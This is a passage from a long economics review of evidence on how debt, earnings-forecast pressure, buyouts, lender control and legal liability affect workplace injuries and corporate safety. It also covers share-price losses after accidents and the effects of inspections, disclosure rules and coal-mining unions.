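The bigger problem with the crisis test is that the two groups worked in different industries, and their injury rates were already diverging before credit became scarce. Cohn and Wardlaw repeated the test several times, each time matching workplaces on a different characteristic, one of which was the earlier trend in injury rates. Injuries rose more at the exposed companies every time, and all but one of the results were statistically significant. The oil test covers just 150 workplaces at 19 companies, and the oil price may have directly affected costs or sales at some of them.

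The benefits of the tax holiday and of high oil prices were larger at companies with more debt, where extra cash should matter most.

### Why an older study found indebted firms safer

Golbe and Filer, in *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, found the opposite about debt. They used 5,492 inspections by OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, at 793 plants in thirteen industries between 1972 and 1987. After adjusting for lasting differences between plants, they found fewer serious violations at plants whose owners had more debt. Ten percentage points more debt was associated with about 6.5 percent fewer violations if the owner was losing money, and 5 percent fewer if it had an operating margin of up to 10 percent. At more profitable companies there was no clear link.

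A profit margin five percentage points higher was associated with about 17 percent fewer serious violations, as the theory of cash pressure predicts. These results therefore conflict with Cohn and Wardlaw's mainly on debt.

Cohn and Wardlaw point out that Golbe and Filer's older study was small and did not use fixed effects. The lack of fixed effects probably does not explain the conflict. Golbe and Filer used random effects, a related method that removes only part of the lasting differences between plants. This changed their estimate from more violations at indebted companies to fewer, and removing the rest of the differences would probably have pushed it further in the same direction.

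A better explanation is that one study counted injuries and the other counted violations. OSHA's safety rules mostly specified machinery and procedures. Lenders like machinery because they can check that it exists and seize it if the borrower defaults. An indebted company might therefore buy the machine guards that the rules required but save on training and supervision. It would then have fewer violations but more injuries, so both studies could be right. Golbe and Filer warn that fewer violations may reflect a change in how a company pursues safety rather than safer work.

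The two studies also measured debt differently. Golbe and Filer divided a company's debt by the sum of its debt and the market value of its shares. If a company has $100 million of debt and $300 million of shares, its debt ratio is 25 percent. If the share price halves, the ratio rises to 40 percent although the company has borrowed nothing. Share prices often fall in slumps, when factories are less busy, so lower production may explain some of the drop in violations. Golbe and Filer adjusted for changes between three broad political periods but not for each year, whereas Cohn and Wardlaw compared workplaces in the same industry and year.

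The link may also reflect which companies lenders chose. If banks in the 1970s and 1980s lent most readily to stable, well-run companies, those companies would have had more debt and better safety even if borrowing had no effect on safety. Or debt may have improved safety, because lenders monitor borrowers and because managers close to bankruptcy know an accident could ruin the company. This would fit the stronger link at companies that were losing money, though limited liability should push such companies toward less safety.

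OSHA was more likely to penalise indebted companies even though they had fewer serious violations. Golbe and Filer wondered whether the agency was treating these companies more harshly, but inspectors may also have seen dangers that the count of serious violations missed. The newer study deserves more weight on whether debt leads to worker injuries, because it measured injuries directly and had much more data.

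Earlier studies of individual high-hazard industries, reviewed by Golbe and Filer, had mixed results. Railways in financial difficulty in the 1960s seemed to have weaker safety records, and trucking companies with stronger finances did better in roadside inspections. But a 1989 study of nuclear plants, which used bond ratings to measure financial strength, found no sign that economic incentives affected safety.

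### Companies that just meet forecasts

A company with plenty of cash can still miss an earnings forecast. Stock market analysts publish estimates of each company's quarterly earnings per share, and a company's share price may fall if it misses them even slightly. When eBay missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent, its share price fell 22 percent, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

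*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met their earnings forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share with companies that missed it or beat it by more. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports that the sample included more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. The median injury rate was 4.24 per 100 workers at companies that met or just beat the forecast and 3.69 at the others. The gap was about 12 percent after adjustment for other differences. This resembles the peak in accidents that Madsen found at airlines near their profit goals.

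The study examined two ways the pressure might affect workers. One was lower spending, measured by unusual cuts in discretionary spending per employee, a broad category that includes training and supervision. Among companies that just met the forecast, those with deeper cuts had more injuries.

The other was a heavier workload. At companies that just made the forecast, a 10 percent rise in production per employee was associated with about 1 percent more injuries, relative to other companies. Ozel said in Magelssen (2017), *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says*, that people may work overtime or work faster, and forget safety procedures as a result. But even a 20 percent rise in production per employee would account for only 2 percentage points of the 12 percent gap. Company accounts are a crude measure of how hard people work, so the true effect of workload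 may be larger.

The link between forecasts and injuries was weaker where injuries had worse consequences for managers or where someone else defended safety. Among companies that narrowly met the forecast, injury rates were more than 6 percent lower at workplaces with a large union presence and 4.8 percent lower in states with expensive workers' compensation insurance. Companies that relied heavily on contracts with governments, which may refuse bids from firms with poor safety records, also had fewer injuries.

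None of this proves that the forecasts caused the injuries, because companies do not land just above a forecast at random. If orders surge late in the quarter, a company may hire new people, run extra shifts and just reach the forecast without any manager aiming for it, and any extra injuries would then come from production pressure rather than pressure to meet the target. The two-cent rule is also uneven across companies, since two cents is trivial for a company that earns $5 a share but a lot for one that earns ten cents. But the comparison group includes companies that narrowly missed, and some of them probably took the same risks. If so, 12 percent underestimates the effect of the pressure.

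Later studies described by UCLA Anderson Review found related patterns. Companies close to their forecasts released about 15 percent more toxic pollution and were nearly 14 percent more likely to underpay workers illegally. In another study, workplaces that executives could easily reach from headquarters normally had fewer safety violations, but they had more when managers were under pressure to meet a forecast, which suggests that the pressure comes from the top. These studies support Caskey and Ozel's findings, but many researchers have copied Caskey and Ozel's method of identifying companies under pressure, so any flaw in it could affect several results.

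Analyst coverage may also reduce injuries. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts, especially local ones. The effect was strongest in companies with weak internal oversight and in industries with few union members. Managers also talked more about safety on earnings calls when more analysts were present. A company may well be safer overall because of this scrutiny and still neglect safety in a quarter when it can only just meet the forecast.

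### What happened after buyouts

If quarterly forecasts harm safety, workers should be safer once their company leaves the stock market. Companies leave the market in many private equity buyouts, in which an investment firm buys a company, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aims to sell it some years later.

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found a large and lasting fall in injury rates after buyouts of listed American companies. The fall was 11 to 15 percent, according to Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*. OSHA also recorded fewer violations. Cohn said in Buyouts' *Take-privates may make companies safer* that the researchers had, if anything, expected the opposite.

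Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw's explanation is that a buyout relieves managers of the pressure to produce good short-term results. The best evidence for this is in an earlier draft of their paper (2018), which found that injuries fell after buyouts of listed companies but not after buyouts of companies that were already private. If private equity firms simply managed companies better, injuries should have fallen in both groups, unless the private companies had less room for improvement.

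The draft also addressed two ways recorded injuries could fall without work becoming safer. New owners might give dangerous jobs to outside contractors, whose injuries would not appear in the company's records, or workers who feared for their jobs might stop reporting injuries. Both are more likely where a company is cutting jobs, but injuries did not fall further where it cut more of them. The job cuts were also concentrated in workplaces that were already fairly safe.

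But investors choose which companies to buy, and may prefer those with problems that are easy to fix. Injuries fell most at companies that later returned to the stock market. UCLA Anderson Review suggests that owners want a clean safety record to show future buyers. If so, the buyout replaced a quarterly target with a more distant one that rewards safety, rather than freeing managers from targets.

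Coal mining provides a similar comparison in a high-hazard industry. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) found that safety at American coal mines got much worse under listed companies, mainly at the mines where productivity rose most. The paper attributes this partly to shareholders knowing less than managers about conditions at the mine, and partly to private owners' ties to the local community. A private owner who lives among the miners has a reason to protect them unrelated to earnings forecasts. An investment firm in a distant city has no such ties, so only the first explanation could also apply to buyouts.

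Buyouts seem to protect workers, but they may not protect customers. HealthExec's *When private equity moves in, safety performance falls off* describes a study of American hospitals between 2009 and 2019 in which patient safety worsened after private equity firms took over. The researchers mainly blamed a shortage of staff. Fewer patients died at these hospitals than at others, but that may be because these hospitals treated younger patients and transferred more of them elsewhere.

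### When lenders take control

Debt can also affect safety by giving lenders a say in how a company operates. Loan contracts often contain covenants, which are conditions such as a minimum ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. If a borrower breaks one, the lender can demand early repayment or use that threat to raise the interest rate, reduce the available credit or press for cost cuts.

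*Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* (Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar, 2023) studied 2,049 companies between 2000 and 2017 using regression discontinuity, which compares cases just on either side of a threshold. A company slightly below the ratio its loan requires should be much like one slightly above it, except that its lender has gained power.

In the year after breaking a debt covenant, companies had 22 percent more safety violations than would otherwise be expected. The figure was 25 percent among companies within 20 percent of the covenant threshold. Chatterjee and colleagues call these violations "accidents", but they are OSHA enforcement actions, and they may have risen because anxious or dismissed workers complained more, which led to more inspections. This is probably not the whole explanation, because reported injuries also rose in a separate survey of larger workplaces.

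They also report that penalties rose by 83 percent, but the usual interpretation of their estimate gives an increase of about 15 percent. Neither figure is very informative, because they added one to each penalty before taking logarithms and many companies had no penalties.

The harm probably came partly from job cuts. Chatterjee and colleagues cite research finding that companies cut staff by about 10 percent in the year after breaking a covenant, which would leave more work for the remaining workers. Violations rose clearly at heavily indebted companies but not at others, as one would expect if a cash shortage were the cause.

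Injury rates also rose clearly after a covenant breach at companies without a credit rating and at those with fewer union members, but not at rated or highly unionised companies. However, the differences between rated and unrated companies, and between more and less unionised ones, are well within the range of chance. For example, the estimated effect was 0.023 at unrated companies and 0.015 at rated ones. The study therefore offers little evidence that either credit ratings or unions protect workers after a breach.

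### Distracted shareholders

More power for lenders seems to make workplaces less safe, but more attention from shareholders may make them safer. *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility* (Zhang, 2025) measured how distracted each company's large investors were by events elsewhere. For example, if bank shares crash, the managers of a fund that owns shares in banks and a steelmaker will probably pay less attention to the steelmaker, although nothing there has changed.

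In more than 46,000 yearly workplace records, a one-standard-deviation increase in investor distraction was associated with about 15 percent more injuries. Companies with distracted investors also spent less on safety, gave employees more work and manipulated reported earnings more. The link was stronger at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board, and at those facing a greater threat from competitors.

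The measure is valuable because accidents at a steelmaker cannot cause a crash in bank shares. But the size of the effect is hard to believe. It is nearly three times that of a one-standard-deviation rise in debt, even though many managers might not notice the change in investors' attention.

Zhang's result also seems to conflict with the idea that buyouts help by freeing companies from shareholders. Both can be true if share price reactions to quarterly earnings cause the harm, while large investors who follow a company closely discourage managers from cutting corners to meet the forecast.

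### Debt and product recalls

Debt may also affect customers' safety. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe.

Kini and colleagues also used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries, and looked at companies with a lot of debt falling due when the financial crisis began, as Cohn and Wardlaw did for injuries. This makes poor management a less likely explanation. As with medicines, recall counts may understate how many faulty products these companies sold, because a company short of money has good reason to avoid an expensive recall.

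### Cash pressure and target pressure

The evidence that cash pressure raises injury rates is fairly strong because some of it comes from events that managers did not control. Those events changed injury rates by only 2 to 3 percent. The gap associated with earnings-target pressure is larger, at about 12 percent, but no comparable outside event puts some companies close to a forecast and not others.

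Buyouts usually increase the pressure from debt while removing the pressure from quarterly forecasts. If a buyout raises a company's debt-to-assets ratio by 30 percentage points, Cohn and Wardlaw's estimate implies about 8 percent more injuries. But injuries fell by 11 to 15 percent after buyouts, so under this assumption, changes other than debt must have reduced them by roughly a fifth.

Freedom from earnings forecasts is unlikely to explain all of that improvement. A listed company is only sometimes close to its forecast, so removing the forecast should on average lower injury rates by less than the 12 percent that Caskey and Ozel found. Better management may explain some of the improvement. Debt may also do less harm when a wealthy owner can put in more money, because spending on safety is limited by how much cash a company can get rather than how much it owes.

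The distinction affects which remedies would work. Easier credit should make a company safer if it wants to repair its machinery but cannot afford to, but it would do little for a company that has the money and is delaying repairs until after the quarter ends.

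## Do firms lose money when they are unsafe?

Hausman thought the sold reactors stayed safe because an unsafe reactor loses its owner a lot of money. If every high-hazard firm paid in full for the harm it caused, profit and safety would rarely conflict. Researchers usually test whether firms bear this cost by looking at how a company's share price changes after an accident.

Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to safety, so researchers calculate an abnormal return:

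abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movement that day

Suppose a company's shares normally move in step with the market. If they fall 2 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, the abnormal return is −3 percent. Researchers add up these returns over the days around an accident and average the totals across many accidents. This average is roughly what investors expect an accident to cost the company after insurance, and it excludes the harm to everyone else.

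### What a crash costs an airline

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that a crash cost the airline's shareholders an average of about 1 percent of the value of their shares, or $4.5 million. They called this quite small next to the total social cost of an accident. At $6.5 million per life, the value used in the coal mining calculation, 100 deaths come to $650 million, which is nearly 50 times the shareholders' loss even after tripling that loss to allow for inflation.

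Investors reacted more strongly when the airline was to blame. According to Stamolampros, Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in 1989 that shares fell about 2.5 percent after such crashes. Regulation (1987), apparently describing an early version of their work, put the loss at 2.4 percent, or $7.3 million, after crashes caused by pilot error. Other crashes had no effect on share prices. This difference is encouraging because an airline gains a reason to be careful only if carelessness costs it more than bad luck, but $7.3 million is still a small sum for a crash.

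Passengers added little to the penalty. Borenstein and Zimmerman found almost no loss of demand after crashes before deregulation, and only weak signs of a loss after deregulation. Moses and Savage put the temporary loss at about 15 percent of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average jet airline. An airline saves little by flying with empty seats, so a loss that large should have cost shareholders more than the $4.5 million they lost. The estimate of lost demand may be too high. After a DC-10 crashed at Chicago in 1979, other airlines that flew the DC-10 gained market share.

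Insurance covers most of the direct costs of a crash, including compensation and the lost aircraft. Mitchell and Maloney attributed part of the fall in share prices to higher premiums, so airlines pay for some of this later. But a premium that rises after a crash gives an airline less incentive to be safe than one that rises when it cuts maintenance.

### When would cutting safety pay?

Suppose an airline can save money each year by inspecting its aircraft less often, and that this raises the yearly chance of a crash by 1 in 1,000. If a crash costs shareholders $4.5 million, the expected cost is

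$4.5 million × 1/1,000 = $4,500 a year

Using Mitchell and Maloney's figure for crashes that are the airline's fault, the expected cost to the airline is only $7,300. Any larger saving would be profitable unless regulators, insurers or courts added to that cost. If the crash would kill 150 people, the expected harm is about $975,000 a year. A cut that saved $100,000 would therefore benefit the airline even though the expected harm to passengers was far greater than the saving. That cut would be unprofitable only if a crash cost the airline more than $100 million.

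The example leaves out several costs that might deter the airline:

- **Insurance.** If an insurer would have to pay $500 million after a crash, and could see that the airline was inspecting less, it should charge about $500,000 a year more. If it could not see this, it would charge nothing extra until something went wrong.
- **Regulation.** Inspectors can fine an airline or ground its aircraft before anyone is hurt.
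- **Ruin.** An average hides the worst cases. ValuJet had to suspend its operations after its 1996 crash. If one crash in ten destroyed an airline worth $500 million, that alone would add $50 million to the average cost of a crash, or $50,000 a year in this example.
- **Smaller failures.** Neglected aircraft also cause delays and cancelled flights, which are far more common than crashes.

Managers also have personal reasons not to risk killing people, regardless of the share price, though they may expect to leave before any crash happens. The $4,500 is therefore best read as the share-price penalty alone, which is much too small to protect passengers without legal safeguards.

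### Aircraft makers and the cost to Boeing

Manufacturers lose more than airlines do when a crash raises doubts about the aircraft. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, studied fatal American crashes between 1966 and 1981. When the aircraft's soundness was in question, its manufacturer lost an average of $21.3 million, or 3.7 percent of its share value. Chalk concluded that lawsuits and regulation could not explain the whole loss, so part of it came from the market. That is plausible, because a design flaw affects every aircraft of the same type, and the airlines that buy them know far more about aircraft than passengers do.

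Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found faults in Boeing's software, and regulators around the world grounded the model. The grounding cost Boeing billions of dollars, according to the Ukrainian newspaper Закон і Бізнес's *Майже 30 мільйонів за загибель одного пасажира заплатить Boeing* (2026).

Juries were still ordering Boeing to pay damages in 2026, awarding $49.5 million and $29 million to the families of two people killed in the Ethiopian crash (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Boeing må betale millionerstatning til etterlatte etter flystyrt*). Both awards are several times the value that economists usually place on a statistical life. Most families settled for undisclosed sums, so it is not publicly known whether Boeing paid as much for the other deaths. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*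 (Ryan, 2026) describes a separate $444.5 million fund for the estates of all 346 victims, which works out at about $1.3 million each.

These losses did not prevent further failures. In January 2024 a door panel tore off a 737 MAX in flight. A later FAA audit found that Boeing's production of the aircraft had failed 33 of 89 tests. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) measured abnormal returns around eight events in the first half of 2024: seven nonfatal incidents involving Boeing aircraft and a critical report by accident investigators. The table shows the averages.

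| Manufacturer | Day before to day after | Day before to five days after |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | −3.7% | −6.3% |
| Airbus | +2.1% | +3.9% |
| Embraer | +2.5% | +3.6% |

Investors evidently expected Boeing to lose business to its rivals. But the average for the longer period probably exaggerates the loss per incident. Three of the events took place between 7 and 11 March, so their periods overlap and the average counts the same fall in Boeing's shares up to three times. The door panel incident is cleaner evidence because no other event was close to it. In that case, Boeing's shares fell 11 percent relative to the market over the longer period.

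Airline shares as a whole did not react, but shares of airlines with mostly Boeing fleets fell. These airlines could not easily switch manufacturers, and demand for the 737 MAX continued. Digital Journal's *Boeing gets order for 100 737 MAX jets from leasing company SMBC* (2026) reports that the company ordered 100 more of the jets in July 2026.

Cró and colleagues trace Boeing's trouble to its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, after which, they say, cost-cutting displaced an engineering culture. They also mention staff losses and supply problems after the pandemic, and their share-price data cannot distinguish between these explanations. But Boeing's record shows that a company can lose billions of dollars through poor safety and still be unsafe five years later. Such losses make a firm safer only if its managers foresee them and can fix what is wrong.

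### Chemical disasters and drug recalls

Share prices fall by a similar percentage after chemical accidents and airline crashes. A 2010 study by Gunther Capelle-Blancard and Marie-Aude Laguna, reviewed in *The Impact of Industrial Incidents on Stock Market Volatility* (Corbet, Larkin and McMullan, 2020), found average losses of 0.8 to 1.3 percent over the two days after a chemical disaster. The losses lasted about six months and were larger when the accident hurt people or polluted the surroundings. But a study of 209 energy accidents between 1973 and 2007 found no significant reaction, even to the more expensive ones.

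Investors may not react to frequent, minor accidents because they have already allowed for them in the share price. This explanation makes little sense for disasters. If investors think a company has a 1 percent chance of a disaster this year, they have deducted only 1 percent of the loss from its expected profit, so the company's value should still fall by the other 99 percent if the disaster happens.

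Corbet and colleagues' own estimates are much larger. They calculate from 77 accidents at listed American companies that each death cost shareholders between $465 million and $720 million, with the highest figure for accidents caused by company violations. These estimates, which would give companies an overwhelming financial reason to prevent deaths, are very unlikely to be right. At $720 million a death, the 2008 explosion at Imperial Sugar, which killed 14 people, would have cost shareholders about $10 billion, many times what the company was worth. The estimates are probably so high because of a few very large companies, whose market value can change by billions of dollars in an ordinary week.

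Their estimate of $14 million per injury also appears to contain an error. They attribute $196 million of Chevron's loss after a 2012 refinery fire to the 14,003 injuries it caused, which is $14,000 each. At $14 million each, the injuries would have cost $196 billion, nine times the total fall in Chevron's value.

The largest disasters do cost companies a lot of money. A study that Corbet and colleagues cite estimated the stock market loss from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill at $104.8 billion, falling to $68.2 billion once BP had sealed the well. BP set aside $53.5 billion. Most companies could not pay that much, and limited liability would leave their victims with part of the cost.

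Drug recalls also cost firms more than crashes cost airlines, according to Stamolampros. Lost sales are a likely reason, since Ishitani found that a recall cut wholesalers' and pharmacies' purchases of a drug by 60 percent. The penalty can still be small compared with what the firm earned beforehand. Merck's $4.85 billion Vioxx settlement was less than two years' sales of the drug at the 2003 rate, although sales are not profit and Merck had other legal costs.

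### Do safer organisations last longer?

Disasters are rare, but ordinary injuries affect a firm's costs every year. The Oregon study mentioned earlier, *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020), found that firms that prevented injuries were less likely to survive over a 25-year period. If safety were profitable, we would expect them to be more likely to survive.

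Pagell and his colleagues, who judged safety by workers' claims for disabling injuries, found that organisations with claims survived up to 56 percent longer than those without. They counted an injury as disabling if it kept someone off work for at least three days or seemed likely to be permanent, and an organisation as surviving if it kept operating, even under a new owner. The difference was greatest among large, old organisations. Organisations with more than 100 employees were more likely to survive if they had claims, unless the claims cost more than about $9 million in a single quarter, which almost never happens. Organisations with fewer than 30 employees had little or no such advantage, and expensive claims were more likely to harm young, small or fast-growing organisations.

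Fisher College of Business reports that most of the researchers had expected safer organisations to do better. They concluded that preventing all injuries costs a firm more than allowing some, and that regulation should make injuries more expensive or safety more rewarding. They do not think managers hurt workers on purpose. Rosbach (2020) notes in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds* that the data could not show why organisations with claims lasted longer.

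Organisations with claims could survive longer even if neglecting safety brings no advantage, for at least two reasons. First, long-lived organisations have more time to record a claim. If every organisation has a 10 percent chance of a claim each year, one that lasts two years has a 19 percent chance of ever having one, and one that lasts twenty years has an 88 percent chance. Comparing organisations quarter by quarter would remove most of this problem. Second, having plenty of orders could both increase a firm's injuries and help it survive. Metal mines, for example, had more injuries when prices were high. Pagell and his colleagues adjusted for growth and output per worker, but partly with rough proxies.

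Cohn and Wardlaw's main finding was that injuries rise with debt, but their result on the cost of injuries was more hopeful. They compared each listed company's market value, as a multiple of its assets, with its injury rate the year before. When the injury rate rose by one standard deviation, market value fell by 6.1 percent of the book value of the company's assets. For a company worth one and a half times its assets, that is about 4 percent of market value.

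They then estimated the cost of a single injury. One more injury in a year was associated with a $270,780 fall in company value. But injury rates persist, so a company with one extra injury this year can expect 0.65 extra next year, 0.42 the year after, and so on. After discounting, these add up to about 2.7 injuries, so each costs $98,924. Much of this could be extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs, and the rest lost production and higher insurance premiums.

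Cohn and Wardlaw warn that these figures rest on many assumptions and that bad managers could cause both injuries and low firm value. The timing somewhat supports their interpretation that injuries lower value, because value fell after injuries rose, while value in one year was unrelated to injuries in the next.

Both findings can be true. A company can survive for decades while being worth less than it could be, and the samples differed. Cohn and Wardlaw studied listed companies with an average of nearly 17,000 employees, while Pagell and his colleagues studied organisations of every size. In the Oregon results, unsafe firms had the greatest survival advantage among large, old firms. These are the least likely to run out of cash, so the busy-firm explanation fits better than the possibility that safety spending raises a firm's long-term value but leaves it short of cash in a bad year. If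 the busy-firm explanation is correct, the Oregon results are weak evidence that neglecting safety helps a firm, though they still count against the claim that safe firms generally outlast their rivals.

### What happens when the law shields the owner

The penalty for harming outsiders comes mostly from the law. Jonathan Karpoff and two colleagues studied 478 environmental violations and found that the companies' shares fell by 1.7 percent on average. Corbet and colleagues report that in the 148 cases where the fines and damages were known, the fall in value was no larger than those legal costs. Customers and investors apparently imposed no further penalty. If so, we would expect firms to become less careful when their legal liability shrinks.

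Akey and Appel (2021) tested this prediction in *The Limits of Limited Liability*. American law can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million for the worst ones. If the polluter is an insolvent subsidiary, its parent company may have to pay instead. Courts in some parts of the country used to hold parents responsible if they controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting site.

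The ruling changed little in regions where courts already took this narrow view, so Akey and Appel used plants there as a comparison group. They compared plants with the same parent company, and plants that used the same chemicals, across the two kinds of region. Over the next five years, toxic releases to land rose 5 to 9 percent at the newly shielded companies' plants relative to the others.

The plants' output and employment barely changed, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. But pollution-reducing changes to equipment and processes became 15 to 17 percent less common. Investors seem to have valued the legal protection, since shares in the most exposed parent companies rose by about 1 percent around the time the Court heard the case.

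The increase in pollution was concentrated at financially weak subsidiaries, where the parent was most likely to have had to pay for the damage. This is close to what Shavell's theory predicts. The increase was also concentrated where the parent itself was near financial distress or already had environmental liabilities, so cash pressure and limited liability may reinforce each other.

This is among the best causal evidence that liability affects how careful firms are, because the companies did not choose when the Court ruled or which regions the ruling affected. However, the study covers routine releases such as landfill disposal, and the ruling changed only who pays for cleanup, so the effect on explosions could be larger or smaller. The Strategic Management Society reports that a later study found 39 percent higher toxic emissions with each added layer of subsidiaries in a company. That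 is weaker evidence, since companies with dirtier businesses may create more subsidiaries because they expect to be sued.

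## What protected safety in firms under pressure?

Legal liability protects people by making harm expensive for the firm that causes it. Regulators, unions, trade associations and company boards can also protect them. Researchers have measured the effects of several of these safeguards, but mostly on safety in general. Few have tested whether a safeguard also weakens the effect of financial pressure.

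Suppose firms have 4.0 injuries per 100 workers in ordinary years and 4.5 under pressure. Inspections might cut these rates to 3.6 and 4.05, but pressure would still raise injuries by an eighth. A union with the power to stop unsafe work might leave the ordinary rate at 4.0 but hold the rate under pressure to 4.1. In this example, only the union weakens the effect of pressure. To detect this kind of protection, researchers have to measure both the safeguard and the pressure, then check whether pressure does less harm where the safeguard exists.

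A safeguard that works equally well in ordinary years and under pressure is still useful. In the example, an inspected firm under pressure is almost as safe as an uninspected firm in an ordinary year.

### Random inspections

Inspectors usually go where somebody has been hurt or has complained, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with others can make inspections look useless or even harmful. California's safety regulator avoided this problem by randomly choosing some workplaces in high-injury industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The confidence intervals are wide,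 at roughly 2 to 16 percent for injuries and 8 to 40 percent for costs. Inspected firms showed no sign of losing jobs or sales and were no more likely to close.

The regulator chose firms at random, but the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw, so they had to pick comparison firms themselves from the same industries and regions. The two groups had similar injury records beforehand, but because the researchers had picked the comparison firms, the U.S. Department of Labor rated the evidence as moderate in a review with the same title as the study.

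The same researchers later studied a federal programme without this weakness. Between 2001 and 2010, OSHA used a lottery to decide which of 13,251 dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports in its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, that the selected workplaces had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over four years, a result just short of statistical significance. Again, inspections had no significant effect on sales, employment or survival.

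In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate a larger effect for the same programme, with each inspection reducing serious injuries by 9 percent over five years. Part of the gap arises because the lottery did not fully determine who was inspected. About 80 percent of the chosen workplaces received an inspection, but so did 24 percent of the others within a few years. The lottery raised the chance of inspection by 56 percentage points, and dividing the 3 percent estimate by 0.56 gives about 5 percent per inspection. The longer follow-up and differences in method probably explain the rest.

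Extra inspections may add little to safety where inspectors already come often, as they do at underground coal mines. *Data Mining Mining Data* tested more than 200 versions of a model of injuries at these mines, and most showed no significant effect of the regulator's work.

Heavy penalties may do more to protect safety. A 2006 law allowed fines of up to $220,000 for a "flagrant" violation at a mine. After a coal mine received one, its injuries fell by 20 percent and its output per miner fell by 6 percent, according to *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020). Some of the fall in injuries may have been a return to normal after an unusually bad period. The lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries, about half the ratio that Gowrisankaran and colleagues found after mining disasters.

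All these figures are averages across firms in good and bad financial health, so they do not show whether inspections weaken the effect of pressure. Xu and Kim's research on pollution is more relevant because it found that financing shortages raised toxic releases more where enforcement was weak. This suggests that strict enforcement reduces the harm from cash pressure.

Inspections can also miss the worst dangers. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented nearly twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries. This targeting would make sense for warehouses and nursing homes, which were both in the programme. But OSHA paid too little attention to refineries like Texas City because it relied on injury rates.

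### Safety records in financial reports

Regulators can also try to make investors care about safety. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mainly a banking law, required listed mining companies to include their injuries and safety citations in their financial reports, and to notify investors separately whenever an inspector found an imminent danger. The mine regulator already published all this on its website, so the law only made it easier for investors to notice.

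Hans Christensen and three colleagues compared mines owned by listed companies, which the Dodd-Frank Act affected, with mines it did not affect. At the listed companies' mines, citations fell by about 11 percent, injuries by 13 percent and productivity by 0.9 percent, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* The fall in citations suggests that the mines did become safer, because inspectors write the citations, whereas companies might have recorded fewer injuries because they now had to show them to shareholders.

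The cost of the disclosure rule seems modest. If an hour of mining costs $40, the figure Gowrisankaran and colleagues used for coal, the lost productivity comes to about 36 cents per hour worked. If deaths and lesser accidents both fell by 13 percent from the rates their estimates imply, the benefit would be about 45 cents per hour. This calculation is rough, since the rule also covered other kinds of mine, but it suggests that the rule brought more benefit relative to its cost than the changes that followed mining disasters.

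Investors reacted more strongly when a company announced an imminent danger order in a financial filing than when the order appeared only on the regulator's website. Mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much, and the typical fall in the share price was 1.4 percentage points larger. That difference is surprisingly large for information that was already public, and it exceeds the average loss to an airline's shareholders after a crash.

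The effect of Dodd-Frank is harder to isolate because the Upper Big Branch mine, which belonged to a listed company, exploded three months before the act became law. Investors and regulators might have watched listed mining companies more closely after the explosion even without the new rule. These companies may also have had more room to improve, since Gilje and Wittry found that coal mines were less safe when owned by listed companies than when owned by private ones.

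In theory, disclosing safety records should make managers less willing to cut safety to meet earnings targets, because doing so could now displease investors. The overall fall in injuries does not show whether disclosure had this effect. Testing that would require comparing mines whose owners were close to an earnings forecast with mines whose owners were not.

### Unions in coal mines

A union can give workers the power to stop dangerous work when production pressure makes managers reluctant to do so. Under the main contract of the United Mine Workers of America, the largest American miners' union, a mine's safety committee can shut down a hazardous section. Committee members also inspect the mine themselves and accompany government inspectors.

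Earlier studies nevertheless found that union mines had as many injuries as other mines, or more. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, suspected that differences in reporting were the reason. Non-union miners may be more afraid to report minor injuries, while some union miners may exaggerate theirs. She therefore separated "traumatic" injuries, such as fractures, amputations and burns, from those that are easier to hide or dispute.

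Her sample covered 2,645 underground coal mines between 1993 and 2010. The table shows the difference in injuries per hour worked between union mines and similar non-union mines. The last column adds confidential data on each mine's geology, mining methods and ownership, available only from 1998.

| Outcome | Main estimate | With confidential data |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | −65% | −58% |
| Traumatic injuries | −24% | −31% |
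| Other injuries | +35% | +26% |
| All injuries | +15% | +5% (within chance) |

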